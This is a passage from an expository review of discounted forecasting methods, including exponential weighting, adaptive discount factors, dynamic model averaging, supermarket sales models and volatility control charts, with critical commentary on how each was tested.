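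The main test used 97 quarterly American series, including prices, employment, interest rates and money. The data began in 1960, and the one-quarter-ahead forecasts covered 1992 to the third quarter of 2008. The benchmark was a first-order autoregression fitted to all the data available at the time of each forecast. In the table, a relative error below 1 means a smaller mean squared error than the benchmark's. The last two columns give the number of series with a statistically significant difference.

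| Weights | Mean relative error | Median relative error | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, selected rate | 0.88 | 0.98 | 22 | 4 |
| Exponential with an autoregressive term, selected rate | 0.91 | 0.99 | 21 | 2 |
| Exponential, fixed at "0.95" | 2.00 | 1.02 | 19 | 32 |
| Exponential, fixed at "0.9" | 1.47 | 1.03 | 22 | 31 |
| Exponential, fixed at "0.8" | 1.13 | 1.05 | 23 | 24 |
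| Exponential, fixed at "0.7" | 1.03 | 1.08 | 21 | 22 |
| Moving average, selected length | 1.95 | 1.05 | 16 | 32 |

On a typical series, selecting the rate hardly improves on the autoregression. It mostly prevents bad losses. The four fixed rates in the table beat the benchmark on about as many series as the selected rate did, but lost to it on five to eight times as many. Two more extreme fixed rates, 0.99 and 0.5, beat the benchmark on only 6 and 14 series, respectively.

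The fixed rates are in quotation marks because their labels seem to be wrong. For independent observations, a discount factor of 0.9 should give a mean squared error about 5 percent above that of the plain average. The published simulations give 10 percent, as a factor of 0.8 should. The other rates and the simulations with negative autocorrelation fit the same pattern, with "0.95" behaving like 0.9, "0.8" like 0.6 and "0.7" like 0.4. If the same program produced the American results, the fixed rates discounted much faster than labeled. The conclusion still holds, because the fixed rates that Giraitis and colleagues tried still covered almost the whole range and none beat the benchmark on average.

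The biggest gains also deserve some suspicion. For the gap between the yield on top-rated corporate bonds and the federal funds rate, the benchmark's squared error was nearly 14 times that of the selected rate. In the simulations, the ratio never exceeded about two, whatever kind of change the series contained. An autoregression with a coefficient near 1 forecasts almost the latest value, as fast discounting does, so such a large difference suggests that the benchmark fitted that series unusually badly. The median is therefore a safer guide than the mean. Giraitis and colleagues also used revised data, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

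### A discount factor that changes

Even a well-chosen constant rate may be wrong for part of the record. Economists using dynamic linear models often fix δ at 0.95 or 0.99. The usual alternative is to run the model with a grid of values and give each a probability, which rises or falls depending on how well that value predicted the latest observation. Over time almost all the probability settles on one value, so δ is effectively constant again.

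Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2023), in *Dynamic linear models with adaptive discounting*, adjust the discount factor δ after every observation. They calculate how a small change in δ would have affected the latest squared error, then move δ in the direction that would have reduced it. Because the results depend on the step size, they run several versions with different step sizes and combine the forecasts.

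They compared this with a grid and with a slower simulation method that treats δ as a hidden quantity. Each test used 100 simulated series of 1,000 observations. The next table gives the average rank for forecast accuracy (1 is best) when the true δ was constant.

| Method | True δ of 0.99 | True δ of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive δ | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| Grid | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| Simulation | 2.47 | 2.91 |

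The adaptive method and the grid were too close to separate. The adaptive method clearly won when the coefficients followed random walks with constant variance, but Yusupova and colleagues let its δ fall to 0.7, while their grid stopped at 0.95. A rough calculation from their variances puts the best constant δ in those tests between 0.90 and 0.95, so a wider grid might have narrowed the gap. When the speed of change alternated between slow and fast, the case an adaptive factor seems designed for, the adaptive method again ranked best, but its lead over the grid was not significant.

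Yusupova and colleagues also forecast quarterly house prices for the UK and its regions. They report that adaptive discounting significantly improved accuracy and needed only a tiny fraction of the simulation method's computation.

### Discounting whole models

A forecaster of house prices could use interest rates, incomes, unemployment and many other variables, and the useful ones may change over time. Ten candidate variables form 1,024 combinations, each giving a different regression. Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues introduced in 2010, runs a dynamic linear model for every combination and averages the forecasts.

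It discounts twice. Inside each model, δ reduces the weight of old data on the coefficients. A second factor, κ, reduces the weight of each model's old successes. Before a new observation, the method raises each model's probability to the power κ and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After the observation, it multiplies each probability by the density p that the model had given to the value that occurred. Starting from equal probabilities, the logarithm of a model's weight is then, up to a constant,

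log p(t) + κ log p(t−1) + κ² log p(t−2) + …

These are Brown's weights again, applied to the models' past scores instead of to past sales.

Suppose that for five years model A gives each month's figure 1.2 times the density that model B does. Without discounting, the odds in favour of A reach 56,000 to 1. If B then becomes the better model by the same margin, B takes another five years to catch up. With κ = 0.95, the odds reach only 32 to 1, and B overtakes A in the fourteenth month. With κ = 0.99, B takes just over three years to overtake A.

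*A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series* (2022) describes dynamic model averaging as needing less computing than other methods that let the weights of models change, but often forecasting less well. Economists have applied it to inflation, exchange rates, gold and house prices. Its weakness is that the user has to choose both factors. Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, call this choice critical to the method's performance, so they developed an adaptive version.

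*Forgetting Approaches to Improve Forecasting* criticises the standard version for applying one forgetting rate to the coefficients of all predictors, although some relationships change faster than others and some variables contain more information. Averaging over models doesn't remove this problem, because a model with both a stable and an unstable predictor still uses the same δ for both.

### Supermarket sales

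Berry and West tested their models of daily sales counts on pasta sales from one American supermarket. They set the discount factors in advance, based on earlier analyses of sales data, at 0.999 for whether an item sells at all and 0.99 for how many units sell. Each model included the price and the day of the week.

Berry and West first checked whether the forecast ranges contained the intended share of outcomes. For a spaghetti that sold about one packet a day, ranges meant to contain 50 percent of the outcomes one day ahead contained 57 percent. For a popular spaghetti, with about ten sales a day and occasional jumps to over 40, the ranges were too narrow. Adding the daily random effect, with its factor ρ set at 0.2, largely corrected this. They chose that value after trying several on the first year of data.

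In their second test, Berry and West estimated the weekly pattern from total spaghetti sales and used it in the models for single items. An item that sells twice a day has a weekly pattern, but noise hides most of it, and the total shows it much more clearly. They then forecast sales 1 to 14 days ahead, over 100 days. These are the reductions in error compared with models that estimated the pattern from each item alone, averaged over the 14 horizons.

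| Average sales per day | Squared error | Absolute error | Score for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 6% | 2.8% | 7% |
| 3.2 | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| 2.4 | 3% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The zero in the last row results from using absolute error as the measure. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and for an item that sells on one day in ten, both models have a median of zero every day. A shop that judged the models by absolute error alone would see no difference between them, and it would never stock the item if it followed either forecast.

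For each item, horizon and error measure, Berry and West reported results only for the value of ρ that turned out best. They did this for both kinds of model, so the comparison is fairly even, but a shop that had to choose ρ beforehand would see larger errors. They did not test simple smoothing or Croston's method on the same items. Anna Yanchenko, West and colleagues later applied similar models to supermarket revenue, forecasting 12 weeks ahead by product category and passing down information about prices and promotions. They found that some categories benefited from the shared information.

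The developers in these retail studies tested their own models, mostly against simpler versions of them. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, two public benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models, don't yet provide an independent comparison either. Their standard statistical baselines include exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, but no dynamic linear model with discounting.

### Metal prices and control charts

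Triantafyllopoulos (2018), in *Multivariate Stochastic Volatility with Bayesian Dynamic Linear Models*, estimated how much the prices of aluminium, copper, lead and zinc varied and how they moved together, using data from 334 trading days on the London Metal Exchange in 2005 and 2006. Unlike his earlier model, this one lets the noise variances change over time, with a discount factor for each metal, though aluminium and zinc shared one value and copper and lead another.

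He chose the factors on the same data he used to judge them, and his tables compare different settings of the model with each other, not with a GARCH model. One measure divides each squared error by the variance the model had forecast, so the average should be close to 1. With his preferred factors, 0.66 for aluminium and zinc and 0.9 for copper and lead, the averages were 1.05 for aluminium, 0.94 for zinc, 1.37 for copper and 1.34 for lead. Raising the factor for aluminium and zinc from 0.66 to 0.9 lowers their averages to 0.29 and 0.21, so the forecast variances are three to five times too large.

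This mainly measures the fit of the variances, not the accuracy of the return forecasts. Triantafyllopoulos preferred a discount factor of 0.08 for the average return, which makes the forecast for tomorrow almost equal to today's return. If daily returns are independent, the squared error of such forecasts is 85 percent higher than that of forecasting the long-run mean.

He also preferred settings with a low value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 percent of days, or 1 percent in the stricter version. But a low value-at-risk doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that understates risk also produces one. His preferred setting gave a value of 83, which fell to 21 when he held the variances constant, an assumption he had rejected as unrealistic. The proper check is to count how often actual losses exceed the value-at-risk.

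The control chart in Triantafyllopoulos's 2006 paper is meant to raise an alarm when a process stops behaving as it should. Ordinary charts assume independent observations, so autocorrelation can cause false alarms. Triantafyllopoulos forecasts the next observation with a discounted local level model, then compares how probable the observation was under that forecast and under the target for the process. He exponentially smooths the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and the chart signals if the smoothed value crosses a limit.

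In the metals data, Triantafyllopoulos calibrated the chart on 150 days and then watched for changes in volatility. The chart signalled once, on day 172, with a smoothing constant of 0.2 or 0.5, and never with 0.05 or 0.1. Nobody knows whether the volatility changed that day, so we can't tell which constant was right. In the second example, a plastic mould with temperature readings at five points, the chart signalled for most of the period after calibration, in agreement with an earlier chart by Pan and Jarrett. Neither example compares forecast accuracy with another method's or measures how quickly the chart detects a known fault. He left the comparison with other charts for another paper, because a poor time series model could make a good chart look bad.

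He advised trying several values of δ during calibration and keeping the one that forecasts best. The mistake in his printed updating formula interferes with this advice. Under that formula, the level moves by at least 38 percent of each forecast error for every δ below 1, so no choice of δ can make the level move slowly, even when the process hardly changes.
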